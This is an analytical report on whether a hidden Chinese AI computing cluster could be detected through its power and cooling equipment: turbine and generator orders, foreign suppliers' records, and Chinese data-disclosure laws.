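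### Steam turbines for coal and nuclear plants

In a steam power station, a boiler or a reactor turns water into steam at up to about 600 °C, which drives the turbine. Chinese factories have built steam turbines for decades. Dongfang says that all the parts in its coal, hydro, wind and nuclear equipment are made in China, but this claim does not cover gas turbines.

Dongfang made 48.3 GW of steam turbines in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024. Harbin's output of generating equipment was 35.4 GW, according to PUBT's *Harbin Electric publishes 2025 annual report* (2026), though this figure may include hydropower machines. Shanghai Electric also makes steam turbines, which these figures don't include.

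| Base rate | GW | A 1 GW plant as a share |
|---|---|---|
| New generating capacity of all kinds in China, 2025 | about 540 | 0.2% |
| Dongfang's steam turbine output, 2025 | 48.3 | 2.1% |
| Rise in that output since 2024 | 9.8 | 10% |
| Dongfang's stock of steam turbines, end of 2025 | 14.2 | 7% |
| Harbin's equipment output, 2025 | 35.4 | 2.8% |
| Gas-fired capacity that the industry proposes to add per year until 2030 | about 10 | 10% |

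The first row is calculated from China's total capacity, which grew by 16.1 percent in 2025 to 3,890 GW. It exaggerates how easy it would be to hide a plant, because most of the new capacity was wind and solar, which run at full output for only a fraction of the year. A plant for a cluster has to run day and night, so the steam turbine figures are a better comparison. Even in those figures, one company's ordinary growth in one year was enough for nearly ten 1 GW plants.

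The boom has continued. Quartr's *Harbin Electric*, a summary of the company's interim report, gives a forecast of 4,300 GW for the end of 2026, which implies an increase of 410 GW in a year. Zhitong Finance's *Harbin Electric (01133) announced interim results* (2026) reports that coal equipment made up 16.0 billion of the 36.0 billion yuan in contracts Harbin signed in the first half of 2026. CFi.CN's *Dongfang Electric's Gas Turbines Break Through Overseas* (2026) reports that Dongfang's new orders reached 93.5 billion yuan in the first nine months and that its coal-plant deliveries were at their peak.

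A cluster with no grid connection would need spare units. Its builder might install three 660 MW coal units, so that any two could supply 1 GW and still power the plant's own pumps and fans. The three units would equal 4 percent of Dongfang's annual output. Dongfang publishes totals for its output and for sales to its five largest customers, which accounted for 28 percent of its sales in 2025. It reported no individual sales contract as significant that year, although its new orders totaled 117 billion yuan.

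Satellites could easily spot the power station by its chimneys, cooling towers and coal yard, and at full load it would burn about 7,000 tonnes of good coal a day. But China has hundreds of such stations, many of which supply a single smelter or chemical works, so spotting one would not show that it powers an AI cluster. The builder also may not need a new station, because older coal plants have spare capacity as wind and solar farms take over more of the supply. If the cluster were built beside one of these plants, there would be no turbine order to find.

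### Why gas turbines are harder to make

A gas turbine works without a boiler. A compressor squeezes air, a combustor burns gas in it, and the hot mixture expands through rows of blades that drive both the compressor and a generator. Turbines that run hotter convert more of the fuel's energy into electricity, so engineers grade heavy-duty machines by firing temperature. China Daily's *Heavy-duty gas turbine undergoes first ignition test* (2024) lists the classes in rising order as E, F, G/H and J, and puts the F class, the most common worldwide, at around 1,400 °C.

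That is about the melting point of the nickel alloys in the blades, and the alloys weaken well below that temperature. A large turbine in China turns 3,000 times a minute, so each kilogram of blade 1.5 meters from the axis pulls outward with a force equal to the weight of 15 tonnes. A blade has to bear this for years in corrosive gas without stretching enough to touch the casing.

Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and under heat and tension it slowly gives way along the boundaries between them. Foundries avoid this by letting the metal solidify gradually from one end of the mold, so that the turbine blade becomes a single crystal. They cast it around a ceramic core, then dissolve the core to leave narrow channels for cooling air. One stray crystal can ruin the casting, and the risk grows with size, so experience with small aircraft blades only partly carries over to the much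 larger blades used in power stations.

A ceramic coating less than a millimeter thick keeps some of the heat out of the metal. Ceramic and metal expand and contract by different amounts when the turbine starts and stops, so a poorly bonded coating flakes off and the bare metal soon fails. In the combustor, the flame is hard to keep stable. Designers mix the gas with plenty of air before burning it to limit nitrogen oxides, but the resulting flame can go out, travel back into the burner or set off pressure pulses strong enough to damage the machine.

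Brokers quoted in CFi.CN's *Dongfang Electric Wins Canadian Order for 30 G50s* (2026) argue that nobody can copy a gas turbine by taking one apart, because measuring a finished blade doesn't show how it was made and faults may take thousands of hours to appear. Makers have to run their own turbines and use the data to improve them, and Chinese makers long had too few places to do this.

Sources disagree on how far China has closed the gap in materials. Yeung, in *China Closes the Gap in Gas-Turbine Technology*, writes that single-crystal casting spread from military engine programs to power turbines from the mid-2010s, and that Chinese alloys and coatings now match Western ones, but presents no test results for the alloys. Jiang (2026), who spoke to the makers at a trade conference, reports in *Global gas turbine capacity shifts toward China as demand surges* that domestic turbines still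 trail the leading foreign ones in efficiency and operating hours. The shortage of operating hours matters more for judging the materials, because without them neither Yeung nor the makers can know how long the new blades will last.

### What the foreign partners licensed and what they kept

China first tried to obtain gas turbine technology by offering access to its market. Dongfang worked with Mitsubishi, Shanghai Electric with Siemens, and Harbin with General Electric (GE). Dongfang's partnership began in 2002 and brought in Mitsubishi's F-class M701F, the hotter M701J and the smaller H-100, according to Guancha's *China's Heavy-Duty Gas Turbines Break the Foreign Monopoly* (2026).

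Chinese factories eventually made almost 80 percent of the Mitsubishi machines. The Japanese side kept control of maintenance and the remaining 20 percent, mostly the parts in the hot gas. Guancha describes the other two partnerships as much the same. The 80 percent figure overstates the Chinese partner's independence, because a turbine with a Chinese casing and compressor still cannot run without the blades in the hot gas. The agreements also limited where the partners could sell, and Jiang notes that joint ventures often restricted exports.

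Shanghai Electric got around some of these limits by buying 40 percent of Ansaldo Energia, an Italian company that designs and makes turbines, for 400 million euros in 2014. The two then formed a joint venture, Shanghai Electric Gas Turbine. A large shareholder can ask for design knowledge that a licensor would withhold, and Shanghai Electric has since gone further than Harbin in selling and servicing turbines under its own name.

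Harbin stayed closer to its partner, GE. In 2017 it ordered China's first H-class gas turbine, a GE 9HA, for a plant at Junliangcheng in Tianjin (GE, 2017, *GE Awarded Contract for First HA Gas Turbine in China*). According to GE's *Coal-to-Gas Transition in China*, GE supplied the gas turbine and the control system for the whole plant, while Harbin supplied the steam turbine, the generator and most of the remaining equipment. GE therefore provided both the part that was hardest to copy and the software that recorded how the plant ran.

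The two companies set up a joint factory in 2019 to deliver a dozen turbines a year using local components, according to Bloomberg's *China Starts New Locally-Manufactured Gas Turbine for First Time* (2025). Bloomberg describes the plant at Anji, in Zhejiang province, as the first with an advanced gas turbine made in China. However, GE (2021) had already announced that two 9HA.01 turbines for Huizhou, in Guangdong, would come from the joint factory in Qinhuangdao, and the Huizhou plant opened in July 2024. Anji may be the first with the larger 9HA.02. Both models are GE designs, so "made in China" tells readers only that the turbines had their final assembly there.

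### The domestic machines

News reports often give a gas turbine's output without specifying whether the figure covers the turbine alone or a whole combined-cycle unit. In a combined cycle, the turbine's exhaust heats a boiler, and the steam drives a second turbine. A modern gas turbine converts about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. The steam cycle can convert about a third of the remaining 60 percent, or another 20 percent of the fuel's energy. The whole unit is therefore about 60 percent efficient and produces roughly one and a half times as much electricity as the gas turbine alone.

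| Machine | Maker | Turbine alone (MW) | Combined cycle (MW) | Combined-cycle units for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G50 | Dongfang | 50 | about 70 | 15 |
| Taihang 110 | Aero Engine Corporation of China | 110 | about 150 | 7 |
| 300 MW F-class | China United Gas Turbine | 300 | about 450 | 3 |
| Wangting Unit 5 | Shanghai Electric | 300 class | 494 | 3 |
| Tongnan unit | Not announced | about 370 (estimate) | 550 | 2 |
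| GE 9HA.01 | GE and Harbin | about 450 (estimate) | about 670 | 2 |
| GE 9HA.02 | GE and Harbin | 520 to 570 (estimate) | 780 to 850 | 2 |

The estimates divide the combined-cycle figure by 1.5, and the last column leaves out spare units.

Dongfang developed the G50 to end its dependence on Mitsubishi. It started the project in 2009 with a team of about a hundred and spent almost 2 billion yuan on it. According to Guancha, engineers first fired the complete machine in September 2019, and the first commercial unit began supplying the grid in Guangdong at the start of 2023. Dongfang chose 50 MW because it is the entry level for heavy-duty machines, and a maker that has mastered one size can scale the design up or down. Guancha puts the G50's domestic content at 100 percent, while Yeung puts it at more than 90 percent. Hangzhou Turbine, a smaller company, has since developed its own 50 MW F-class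 machine, the HGT51F, and signed the first contract for it in January 2026.

Kazakhstan was the G50's first foreign customer. It ordered three turbines in November 2025, and Dongfang sent the first by truck from Deyang in August 2026, according to CPNN's *China exports first homegrown F-class heavy-duty gas turbine*. A second Kazakh buyer ordered two more that September, according to Eastmoney's *"Dongfang Shuguang" No. 1 Gas Turbine Wins New Overseas Order* (2026), which uses the machine's new name. The largest buyer is the Canadian data center company Eco DC Solutions, which has raised its order from 10 turbines to 30. It expects more than 2.1 GW from them in combined cycle, or about 70 MW each (Eco DC Solutions, 2026). Without steam turbines, the 30 gas turbines would produce 1.5 GW.

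Aero Engine Corporation of China, the state maker of aircraft engines, builds the Taihang 110 gas turbine. It left the factory in September 2025 and produces 110 MW, or just over 150 MW in combined cycle, according to Oil&Gas Advancement's *China Rolls Out 110-Megawatt Heavy-Duty Gas Turbine* (2025).

The 300 MW machine was a national project. The State Council started a program for aircraft engines and gas turbines in 2012, and State Power Investment Group later formed a joint company with Dongfang, Harbin and Shanghai Electric to carry out the turbine work. More than 200 companies, institutes and universities took part, according to *The heaviest weapon of the country!* (2024), an account by Shanghai's industry commission, SHEITC. Shanghai Electric assembled the prototype from over 50,000 parts, and engineers first fired it in October 2024. China Daily quotes a manager of the joint company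 as expecting one unit to produce about 450 MW in combined cycle. First ignition is the start of testing, and the G50 took more than three years to go from that stage to commercial service.

Shanghai Electric put a turbine of similar size into commercial operation sooner, in December 2025, at Unit 5 of the Wangting plant near Suzhou. The 300 MW-class gas turbine is part of a 494 MW combined-cycle unit. World Energy's *China's First Fully Domestic Commercial 300-Megawatt-Class Heavy-Duty Gas Turbine Put into Operation* (2025) emphasizes that Chinese companies control everything from the core parts to maintenance, but it does not call the design Chinese. The design probably derives from an Italian one, since Shanghai Electric got its turbine technology largely through Ansaldo. For monitoring, the domestic parts and service matter more than the design's origin, because Ansaldo gets no information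 from a turbine it doesn't supply or repair.

The 550 MW figure comes from the Tongnan plant in Chongqing. Xinhua's *China's first 550-megawatt F-class gas turbine unit starts power generation* (2026) calls the unit there the largest single F-class unit in the country. Yeung gives its efficiency as 61.66 percent in combined cycle, which suggests that the 550 MW includes the steam turbine's output. The gas turbine alone would then produce about 370 MW. If it produced all 550 MW, it would match GE's largest H-class model. Yeung also calls the unit fully indigenous, but Xinhua names neither the maker nor the designer. A Dongfang engineer told CPNN that independently developed models now reach 550 MW, but he was probably using the combined-cycle figure too.

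Sources give similarly confusing figures for the foreign models. Bloomberg gives about 400 MW for each of Anji's two turbines, while Enerdata's *CHN Energy starts installation of China's largest CCGT gas turbine in Zhejiang* gives 780 MW for each combined-cycle unit. A 400 MW turbine would support a unit of only about 600 MW, so Bloomberg's figure looks too low. An analyst who mistook a turbine's rating for the plant's total output would underestimate the load the plant could serve by about a third.

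### What China still buys from abroad

No domestic design known so far goes beyond the F class. For the hotter H and J classes, Chinese utilities still depend on foreign designs, and even Yeung concedes that Western makers lead there. By March 2025, GE Vernova, which took over GE's power business, had sold 13 of its 9HA turbines to six Chinese projects. Their combined capacity of more than 9.7 GW is over 6 percent of the 150 GW that Bloomberg gives for China's gas-fired fleet.

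Sales of this kind create a long service relationship. At Huizhou, the joint venture agreed to supply spare parts, maintenance, technical support and on-site work for up to 25 years, according to *GE Vernova Signs Long-Term Service Agreement* (2025). It was the fourth such agreement for a Chinese plant with 9HA turbines. The hot parts wear out with running hours and starts, so an owner who cannot get new blades will eventually have to stop the turbine. Once the turbine is installed, this may be the hardest foreign dependence to remove from a cluster's electrical supply.

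The link is weakening for new machines. Shanghai Electric (2026) reports in *Shanghai Electric Secures First Overseas Heavy-Duty Gas Turbine Order* that by September 2026 it had delivered 103 heavy-duty gas turbines and won its first foreign order, for a plant in Malaysia that it will also maintain for 25 years. A company that can make that commitment abroad can also maintain turbines in China. CFi.CN reports that Chinese policy calls for a gas turbine industry under full domestic control by 2030.

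For some components, the dependence has reversed. Jiang reports that GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi now order castings and other parts from Chinese suppliers because their own supply chains cannot keep up with demand. The foreign makers learn something about Chinese foundries from these orders, but nothing about Chinese power plants.

Foreign turbines also now take a long time to get. An official of China's energy regulator said the wait is more than five years in some cases, according to UA.News' *China urges turbine makers to offer products to overseas data centers*. GE Vernova has sold its capacity through 2028. Shanghai Electric had filled its schedule through 2027 by April 2026, and in its September announcement it offered delivery from 2028. A Chinese builder in a hurry would have little reason to order from a foreign maker, especially when coal equipment is available at home.

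### What an observer could conclude from a turbine order

A foreign maker learns a great deal from each sale and often publishes it. GE (2022) disclosed that Shenzhen Energy had bought three 9HA.01 turbines, and gave the district of Shenzhen where they would stand, the planned output of up to 2 GW and the coal plant they would help replace. GE Vernova (2025) reported that the new plant opened almost three years later. GE Vernova (2023) also named the state investment company that ordered two 9HA.02 turbines for the Zhoushan islands and gave the expected output of 1.7 GW.

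The Huizhou plant supplies steam to a chemical complex, Junliangcheng heats part of Tianjin, and the other Guangdong projects in Turbomachinery Magazine's *Chinese CHP Plant Starts Commercial Operation* belong to a provincial utility that is moving from coal to gas. None of these plants was for a data center. An observer who heard of another foreign turbine order in China would assume, almost certainly correctly, that a utility was building a city power plant.

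Probably few Chinese data centers have their own gas turbines, though nobody has published a count. Gas plants make up about 4 percent of China's generating capacity, much of the gas is imported, and coal power is usually cheaper. American developers buy turbines largely because a grid connection would take years. The United States accounted for half of the 38 GW of turbines ordered worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Chinese sites normally connect to the grid, and some contract for power from nearby wind and solar farms. China's energy regulator seems to see the same difference, since it has urged turbine makers to seek data center customers overseas.

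If a builder chose gas, the order would be much easier to notice than one for transformers. Guancha reported a price of about 4 billion yuan for 20 G50s, which together produce 1 GW without steam turbines. That is roughly 70 times the cost of a 1 GW cluster's main transformers and 3 percent of Dongfang's new orders in 2025. The site would also need a pipeline, because generating 1 GW takes about 1.5 billion cubic meters of gas a year even at 60 percent efficiency.

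The list of candidates would also be short. Ten gigawatts of new gas capacity a year amounts to perhaps 15 or 20 large combined-cycle units, compared with 800 to 1,600 main transformers at 220 kV and above, so an analyst could look into every gas unit. The analyst could check who owns each plant, whether a power line leaves the site, and whether a factory or district heating network takes the steam. A plant with no visible customer would be worth examining in satellite images.

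A maker with a service contract could also see how the plant runs. *Shanghai Electric Integrates Industrial AI into Heavy-Duty Gas Turbine Manufacturing and Lifecycle Services* (Shanghai Electric, 2026) describes a platform that monitors performance in real time and draws on data from more than 60 turbines. Foreign makers offer similar services, although Chinese law may limit what a local joint venture can pass on. Gas plants in China often run only when demand is high. Tongnan's expected output of 2.1 billion kWh a year is 22 percent of what its 1.1 GW of capacity could produce running constantly at full power. Anji's planned 7 billion kWh a year is 51 percent of its maximum.

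A cluster draws nearly constant power day and night during training, but annual totals might not show it. Three 9HA.01 units sharing a steady 1 GW load would average 50 percent of their capacity, almost the same as Anji. The maker would need hourly data to tell them apart, and even then a chemical plant with constant demand for power and steam could look the same as a cluster.

The builder could avoid most of this exposure by letting a utility order and own the plant. The utility would connect the plant to the grid, sell the surplus power and sign the service contract in its own name. The foreign engineers would then be visiting an ordinary power station whose largest customer was next door. They might notice the data halls, but a satellite could have seen those by then.

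## Cooling plant and backup generators: how much still comes from foreign firms

Foreign brands are more common in the cooling plants and backup generators of Chinese data centers than in their substations. Many of these foreign-brand machines are made in China, so the main evidence of them abroad is the sales record that a parent company in the United States, Europe or Japan may have. How useful that record is to an outsider depends on what the parent knows about the end user and whether Chinese law allows anyone to share the information.

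### Chillers and liquid cooling

The foreign groups Johnson Controls (under the York brand), Carrier, Trane and Daikin have long sold large chillers in China, and all four have factories there. The Chinese companies Midea and Gree, best known for household air conditioners, now make large chillers too. Vertiv, an American company, is strongest in cooling units for the computer halls. Its Chinese business goes back to 2001, when its predecessor bought a power equipment company from Huawei. The founder of Envicool, now one of Vertiv's main Chinese competitors, once worked in that business. Shenling, another Chinese specialist, has long supplied Huawei.

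Market shares are uncertain because makers rarely report data center chiller sales separately, and many of the available figures come from consultancies that sell rankings. Donghai Securities (2025) calls data center cooling the industry's near-term bright spot and finds that the large foreign makers are all investing in it, so they are unlikely to leave the market to Chinese companies.

Competition among suppliers already seems strong. Shenling (2026) told the Shenzhen stock exchange that its revenue rose from 2.2 billion yuan in 2022 to 3.0 billion in 2024, while its gross margin on equipment fell from 26.6 to 22.9 percent. At the end of September 2025, customers owed it 1.86 billion yuan, nearly seven months of sales. A supplier in that position is unlikely to turn away a customer who asks for secrecy.

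A 100 MW site might need 20 to 25 chillers of 4 MW each, plus spares. Hospitals, shopping centers and factories buy the same machines. In a cold region such as Inner Mongolia, outside air can do much of the cooling for most of the year, and some designs need few chillers or none.

Foreign suppliers are also present inside the finished units, but Chinese companies make each of the main components.

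| Component | Foreign makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal compressors for large chillers | Johnson Controls, Carrier, Trane, Danfoss | Midea, Gree |
| Scroll compressors for smaller units | Copeland, Danfoss | Invotech |
| Expansion valves | Danfoss, Carel | Sanhua, DunAn |
| High-efficiency fans | ebm-papst, Ziehl-Abegg | Yilida, Weiguang |
| Quick couplings for liquid cooling | Stäubli, CEJN, Parker | AVIC Jonhon, Envicool |

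The most demanding compressors have magnetic bearings, which hold the spinning shaft in a magnetic field so that it needs no oil. Danfoss pioneered these compressors for chillers and sells them to other makers, but Midea and Gree have developed their own. According to the trade journal JARN, China now has a national standard for these chillers, which suggests they are no longer a specialty of one or two foreign firms.

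Quick couplings let a technician detach a server without draining the coolant. Each half has to seal itself when disconnected, because a leak could destroy the chips. Nvidia approves suppliers for its racks, which favors established foreign brands, but a builder using Huawei chips or smuggled ones could use unapproved suppliers. Cooling towers are much simpler, and many Chinese companies make them.

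Foreign component makers also produce in China. JARN's *Building Future-Ready Cooling* covers Copeland's business with Chinese data centers, and the journal has reported on a new ebm-papst facility in Xi'an. These suppliers sell mostly to chiller and air conditioner factories, so they seldom learn where the finished units go. A builder who wanted to avoid them could equip a whole cooling plant with Chinese parts, but might need to keep a few more spares.

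### Who makes the diesel engines

A diesel generator set consists of an engine, an alternator that turns the engine's motion into electricity, and controls. The engine accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the cost and is the hardest part to make. Data centers mostly want sets of about 2 MW. These must start within 10 to 15 seconds, while an ordinary set may take up to a minute, according to CCTV Finance's *Orders Run Into Next Year!* (2026).

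Until recently, China depended heavily on foreign engines for backup generators in data centers. *Diesel Generators* (Huang, 2025), a report for the broker Soochow Securities, estimates the shares of engines in Chinese data centers in 2024.

| Engine | Share in 2024 | Type of supplier, according to Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Cummins | 28% | Foreign, imported |
| MTU | 14% | Foreign, imported |
| Caterpillar | 14% | Foreign, imported |
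| Mitsubishi | 14% | Foreign, imported |
| MTU Yuchai | 9% | Joint venture |
| Mitsubishi and Shanghai Diesel | 4% | Joint venture |
| Yuchai | 10% | Chinese |
| Weichai | 7% | Chinese |

Cummins, MTU, Caterpillar and Mitsubishi have a combined share of 83 percent if the joint ventures are counted with the foreign brands. Another report by the same broker, Soochow Securities (2025), put their share at 90 percent five months earlier. Figures that differ this much between reports from one broker are only rough estimates, but foreign designs dominated in both.

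Where Cummins builds its engines matters more for monitoring than the gap between those two figures. Huang counts all Cummins engines as imports, but also lists the company's joint venture in Chongqing, which can make more than 23,000 engines above 0.5 MW each year. If every Cummins engine in the table came from Chongqing, 58 percent of the engines would have been made in China, instead of 30 percent. The real figure is probably in between. An analyst who used import data to count new data centers could therefore miss more than half of the engines, even in a year when foreign brands led the market.

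Yuchai has more foreign ties than its place in the table suggests. Its engines come from Guangxi, but the holding company, China Yuchai (2026), issues its results from Singapore and is listed in New York. Yuchai's generator business owns half of MTU Yuchai, and Rolls-Royce, which owns the MTU brand, holds the other half. Weichai, in Shandong, belongs to a provincial state group and would be a safer choice for a secret project.

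### The shortage and the pace of substitution

Worldwide demand from data centers soon exceeded what foreign engine makers could supply. By September 2025, according to Huang, some Cummins orders took 12 to 18 months, and Caterpillar had orders into 2026. By November 2026, Ifeng's *AI Computing Ignites Demand for Diesel Generators* (2026) reported that Cummins, Caterpillar and Rolls-Royce had filled their capacity into 2027 or 2028.

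At first, Chinese makers could deliver much sooner than foreign ones. On China Yuchai's earnings call for 2025, managers quoted three to four months. That advantage has shrunk. CCTV Finance found Yuchai's large data center models sold out until October 2027, eleven months ahead, and Weichai's parent group has orders into 2028. Parts are also scarce. A crankshaft factory in Guilin that used to keep one or two months of stock now ships everything as soon as it leaves the line.

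| Generator sets or engines for data centers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weichai | about 390 | over 1,400 | over 2,700 (nine months) |
| Yuchai and MTU Yuchai | 750 | over 2,000 | about 1,800 (six months) |
| Demand in China (estimates) | 4,600 | 5,700 | over 6,000 |

The 2024 figure for Weichai is calculated from the roughly 260 percent growth that *AI Power Generation Series (1)* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports for 2025. Both makers' sales include exports, so dividing them by Chinese demand would overstate their share of the Chinese market. At their 2026 pace, the two makers would sell about 7,200 units in the year, more than the roughly 6,000 that the industry association expects Chinese data centers to need. Either many of the engines are exported or the association's estimate is too low.

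Yuchai's own brand and Weichai together supplied roughly 20 to 45 percent of Chinese demand in 2025. The low figure assumes that Weichai exported all its engines, and the high figure that it exported none. For Yuchai, Huang expected the MTU Yuchai venture to sell at least 700 engines to data centers, which leaves about 1,300 of Yuchai's own brand. Managers said on the call that about 10 percent of this brand's sales were exports. Even the low figure is above the two brands' 17 percent share in 2024, and their share has probably risen again since 2025.

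A China Mobile tender shows how quickly a large buyer can change suppliers. In January 2025, Weichai's sister company won the largest share of the order for 2 MW generator sets, with 70 percent of the low-voltage sets and 40 percent of the high-voltage ones. China Mobile is state-owned and has political reasons to buy Chinese equipment, so private operators may have been slower to switch. But its data centers also need reliable backup, and it is unlikely to have placed such an order for engines it considered unproven.

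The main remaining dependence on foreign firms is for fuel-injection parts in the generators' diesel engines. In a modern diesel engine, a pump keeps fuel at very high pressure in a shared pipe called a common rail, and electronic injectors release it in bursts lasting thousandths of a second. Yuchai Marine and Genset Power's draft listing document (2026) discloses that the company imports these pumps and injectors for its high-power engines from a single, unnamed foreign source. That supplier would see only Yuchai's total demand for the parts.

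Yuchai is already trying to secure its supply of fuel injection systems. In March 2026 it took control of Nanyue, a Chinese company that makes them, though China Yuchai does not specify whether Nanyue's products suit the largest engines. A foreign embargo could hurt Yuchai's production in the meantime. Its total inventory turned over every 114 days on average in the first nine months of 2025, so it probably did not have years of spare injectors. The joint venture is more exposed, because a shortage of parts from Germany was already limiting its output in early 2026.

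Even a generator set with a Chinese engine may have a foreign-brand alternator. Leroy-Somer, a French brand, makes alternators in Fuzhou, where it opened a new workshop in March 2025, according to China Daily. Chinese companies also make alternators, so choosing a foreign brand is a matter of preference.

### One cluster among the year's generator orders

A large cluster with full backup would stand out far more among generator orders than among transformer orders. A 1 GW site would need 500 generator sets of 2 MW each, about 8 percent of the demand expected from China's data centers in 2026, but at most half a percent of a year's transformers. Li and Chen put the average price at nearly 3 million yuan per set, so the generators would cost about 1.5 billion yuan, almost 30 times as much as the main transformers.

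An order of that size would still have an ordinary explanation. Zhonglian Data, which has a data center in Ulanqab, told CCTV Finance that it buys about 600 generator sets a year and expects its needs to grow by at least 30 percent annually. It now installs 50 to 60 sets for a single 50,000-square-meter building. Fifty sets would cover a 100 MW cluster, so its order would look like a known operator equipping another building. A secret project could place its order through such a company.

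The builder could also avoid 2 MW sets. Chinese makers sold 409,000 diesel engines for generator sets in 2024, most of them for sets much smaller than 2 MW. Two hundred 500 kW sets would supply a 100 MW site and be hard to pick out among those sales, though they would take up more space and need more maintenance. A cluster used only for training can run with much less backup, since its operator can save its progress regularly and resume after an outage. A search based on generator orders would therefore be better at finding commercial data centers than clusters whose builders expected to be monitored.

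### What the foreign parent knows about the end user

When a foreign company supplies and installs the generators, it may know nearly everything about the site. Cummins (2025) describes a data center that the Agricultural Bank of China built in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei also has a campus. The account names the bank and gives the floor area, the number of computer buildings and substations, and the position of 74 generator sets in four power buildings. Cummins technicians attended a 168-hour test of the sets under load.

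Cummins gives a total capacity of 122.4 MW, which is exactly 68 sets at 1.8 MW each. The 74 sets stand in six groups, each with one spare, so the company apparently left the six spares out of the total. An outsider who counted all 74 and assumed 2 MW for each would get 148 MW, about a fifth too much. Cummins's own records would have given the correct figure. However, this was a bank's data center rather than an AI cluster, and the customer evidently had no objection to publicity.

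Some foreign suppliers publish less. Himoinsa, a Spanish maker owned by Japan's Yanmar, installed about 100 generator sets totaling more than 200 MW at Chinese data centers in 2025, according to Powertrain International's *Himoinsa Delivered more than 200MW Power to China's Data Center Network*. That total alone doesn't identify any site, although the company must know where it installed the sets.

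The parent knows less about the end customers when it sells only engines. Independent assemblers buy engines from several makers, add the alternators and controls, and sell the finished sets under their own names. Cooltech, for example, uses engines from MTU, Cummins, Mitsubishi and others. The engine maker's invoice then shows the assembler's factory rather than the end customer. MTU may learn more through Cooltech because the two own a joint venture, but a board seat does not necessarily give it a list of end customers.

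Distributors add another step between manufacturer and buyer. Yuchai's generator business made 11 percent of its revenue through distributors in the first nine months of 2025, and it warns in its listing document that it has limited control over them. The business also distributes some of MTU Yuchai's engines in China. For those engines, Rolls-Royce's Chinese partner deals with the buyer, and Rolls-Royce may see only the sale to that partner.

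In the same nine months, 15 of the Yuchai unit's customers had other companies pay their bills, for a total of 46.6 million yuan. A buyer could use this arrangement to keep its name off a bank transfer, though the listing document describes the payments as a financial and legal risk and does not suggest that the customers were hiding data centers. The unit stopped accepting such payments in January 2026.

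Warranty registrations and service visits can fill some of these gaps for both generators and large chillers. A builder who wanted to stay hidden could give up the warranty, let the assembler register the machines at its own address, or hire a local repair company. Any of these would cost very little compared with the cluster.

Power Progress' *Power Generation Outlook* (2026) describes a commercial database that tracks generator assembly by country, power range, engine maker and model. An analyst could use it to notice that China was assembling more 2 MW generator sets than its declared data centers seemed to need. The database doesn't identify end users, so the analyst would have to ask the manufacturers or their distributors who had bought the extra sets.

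### What Chinese law lets a subsidiary disclose

A company in China could break the law by answering such a question from a foreign government. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so it covers a sales ledger or an engineer's service report. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business license.

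It is not clear which foreign bodies the article covers. It certainly covers a prosecutor or a court, and probably the office that enforces American export controls. An intelligence agency or an international inspectorate fits the wording less well, but other laws may apply to them. China widened its definition of espionage in 2023 to include documents and data related to national security and interests, and its state secrets law would apply to a cluster that the government had classified.

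Lawyers also disagree about copies already abroad. Article 36 refers to data stored in China, so it seems not to cover a sales record that a subsidiary sent to Indiana months earlier as part of normal business. But if the subsidiary sent the record because a foreign agency had asked for it, Chinese officials could treat the parent as a mere go-between. Under the same law, China also claims authority over data activities abroad that harm its national security.

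Routine reporting to a foreign parent company is mostly legal. Rules that China issued in March 2024 exempt data from international trade, manufacturing and marketing from special export procedures if it contains no personal information or "important data". A company doesn't have to treat its data as important until an authority tells it to or publishes a notice, so sales records for ordinary data centers can continue to reach head offices. For a secret cluster, an official could tell the supplier to keep records of the order in China, and the parent might see only a gap in the serial numbers.

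The US Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case about the French company Aérospatiale, that American courts can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, although judges should weigh the other country's interests. A court could therefore order an American parent to produce records under its control even if Chinese law forbids the subsidiary to provide them. Control is easier to establish for a wholly owned subsidiary than for a joint venture in which the foreign partner holds half.

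A manufacturer that reported a Chinese customer to Washington, and so helped get it onto a sanctions list, might also be liable under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. Article 12 forbids any organization or individual to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the injured party sue. It is disputed whether merely supplying information counts as helping, and whether the article binds a head office that has no staff in China. Under rules from January 2021, the commerce ministry can also forbid compliance with a foreign law if it considers the law's reach into China unjustified.

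The size of a company's Chinese business may matter more than the exact wording of the law. A parent with several factories and thousands of employees in China has much to lose by volunteering records, even if a lawyer thinks this is legal. In 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained local staff. Employees of other foreign companies would have understood that collecting information about Chinese customers could be dangerous.

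China has nevertheless allowed outsiders some access. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department placed Yuchai's main operating company on its Unverified List, a list of companies whose use of American goods US officials have been unable to check. It removed Yuchai two months later. Companies usually leave the list after a successful check, which in China is arranged through the commerce ministry. The threat of losing American supplies gave the ministry a reason to cooperate, but the ministry also knew in advance which company the inspectors would visit.

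An AI agreement that included China could use this route more regularly, because Article 36 allows Chinese authorities to grant foreign requests under a treaty. Inspectors could then compare the generators and chillers at declared sites with the manufacturers' serial numbers and ask where any missing units had gone. The foreign parent company's copy of those numbers would be especially useful, since Chinese officials could not alter it. But it would cover a shrinking share of the market as more builders buy from Weichai, Midea and other companies with no foreign parent.

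## Chinese equipment exports: would longer delivery times reveal a domestic build-up?

Foreign companies that buy from Chinese factories have different evidence from those that sell to China, because they wait in the same queues as Chinese builders. If a secret building program took up much of a queue, foreign customers would wait longer. A government could learn of these delays from its own utilities and data center companies, without China's help.

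### Gladstone AI's argument

The idea comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is mainly about how the United States could protect a national project to build superintelligence. It discusses delivery times because such a project would need Chinese parts.

They claim that China controls most of the industry that makes generators, transformers and other critical data center components. Days after OpenAI announced its Stargate project in January 2025, China announced 1 trillion yuan of AI investment, which they value at $275 billion after adjusting for Chinese prices. They think it naive to expect China to supply American AI companies ahead of its own competing projects. They therefore expect waits for Chinese equipment to "start to lengthen mysteriously", which would be a sign that China was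 quietly keeping the equipment for itself.

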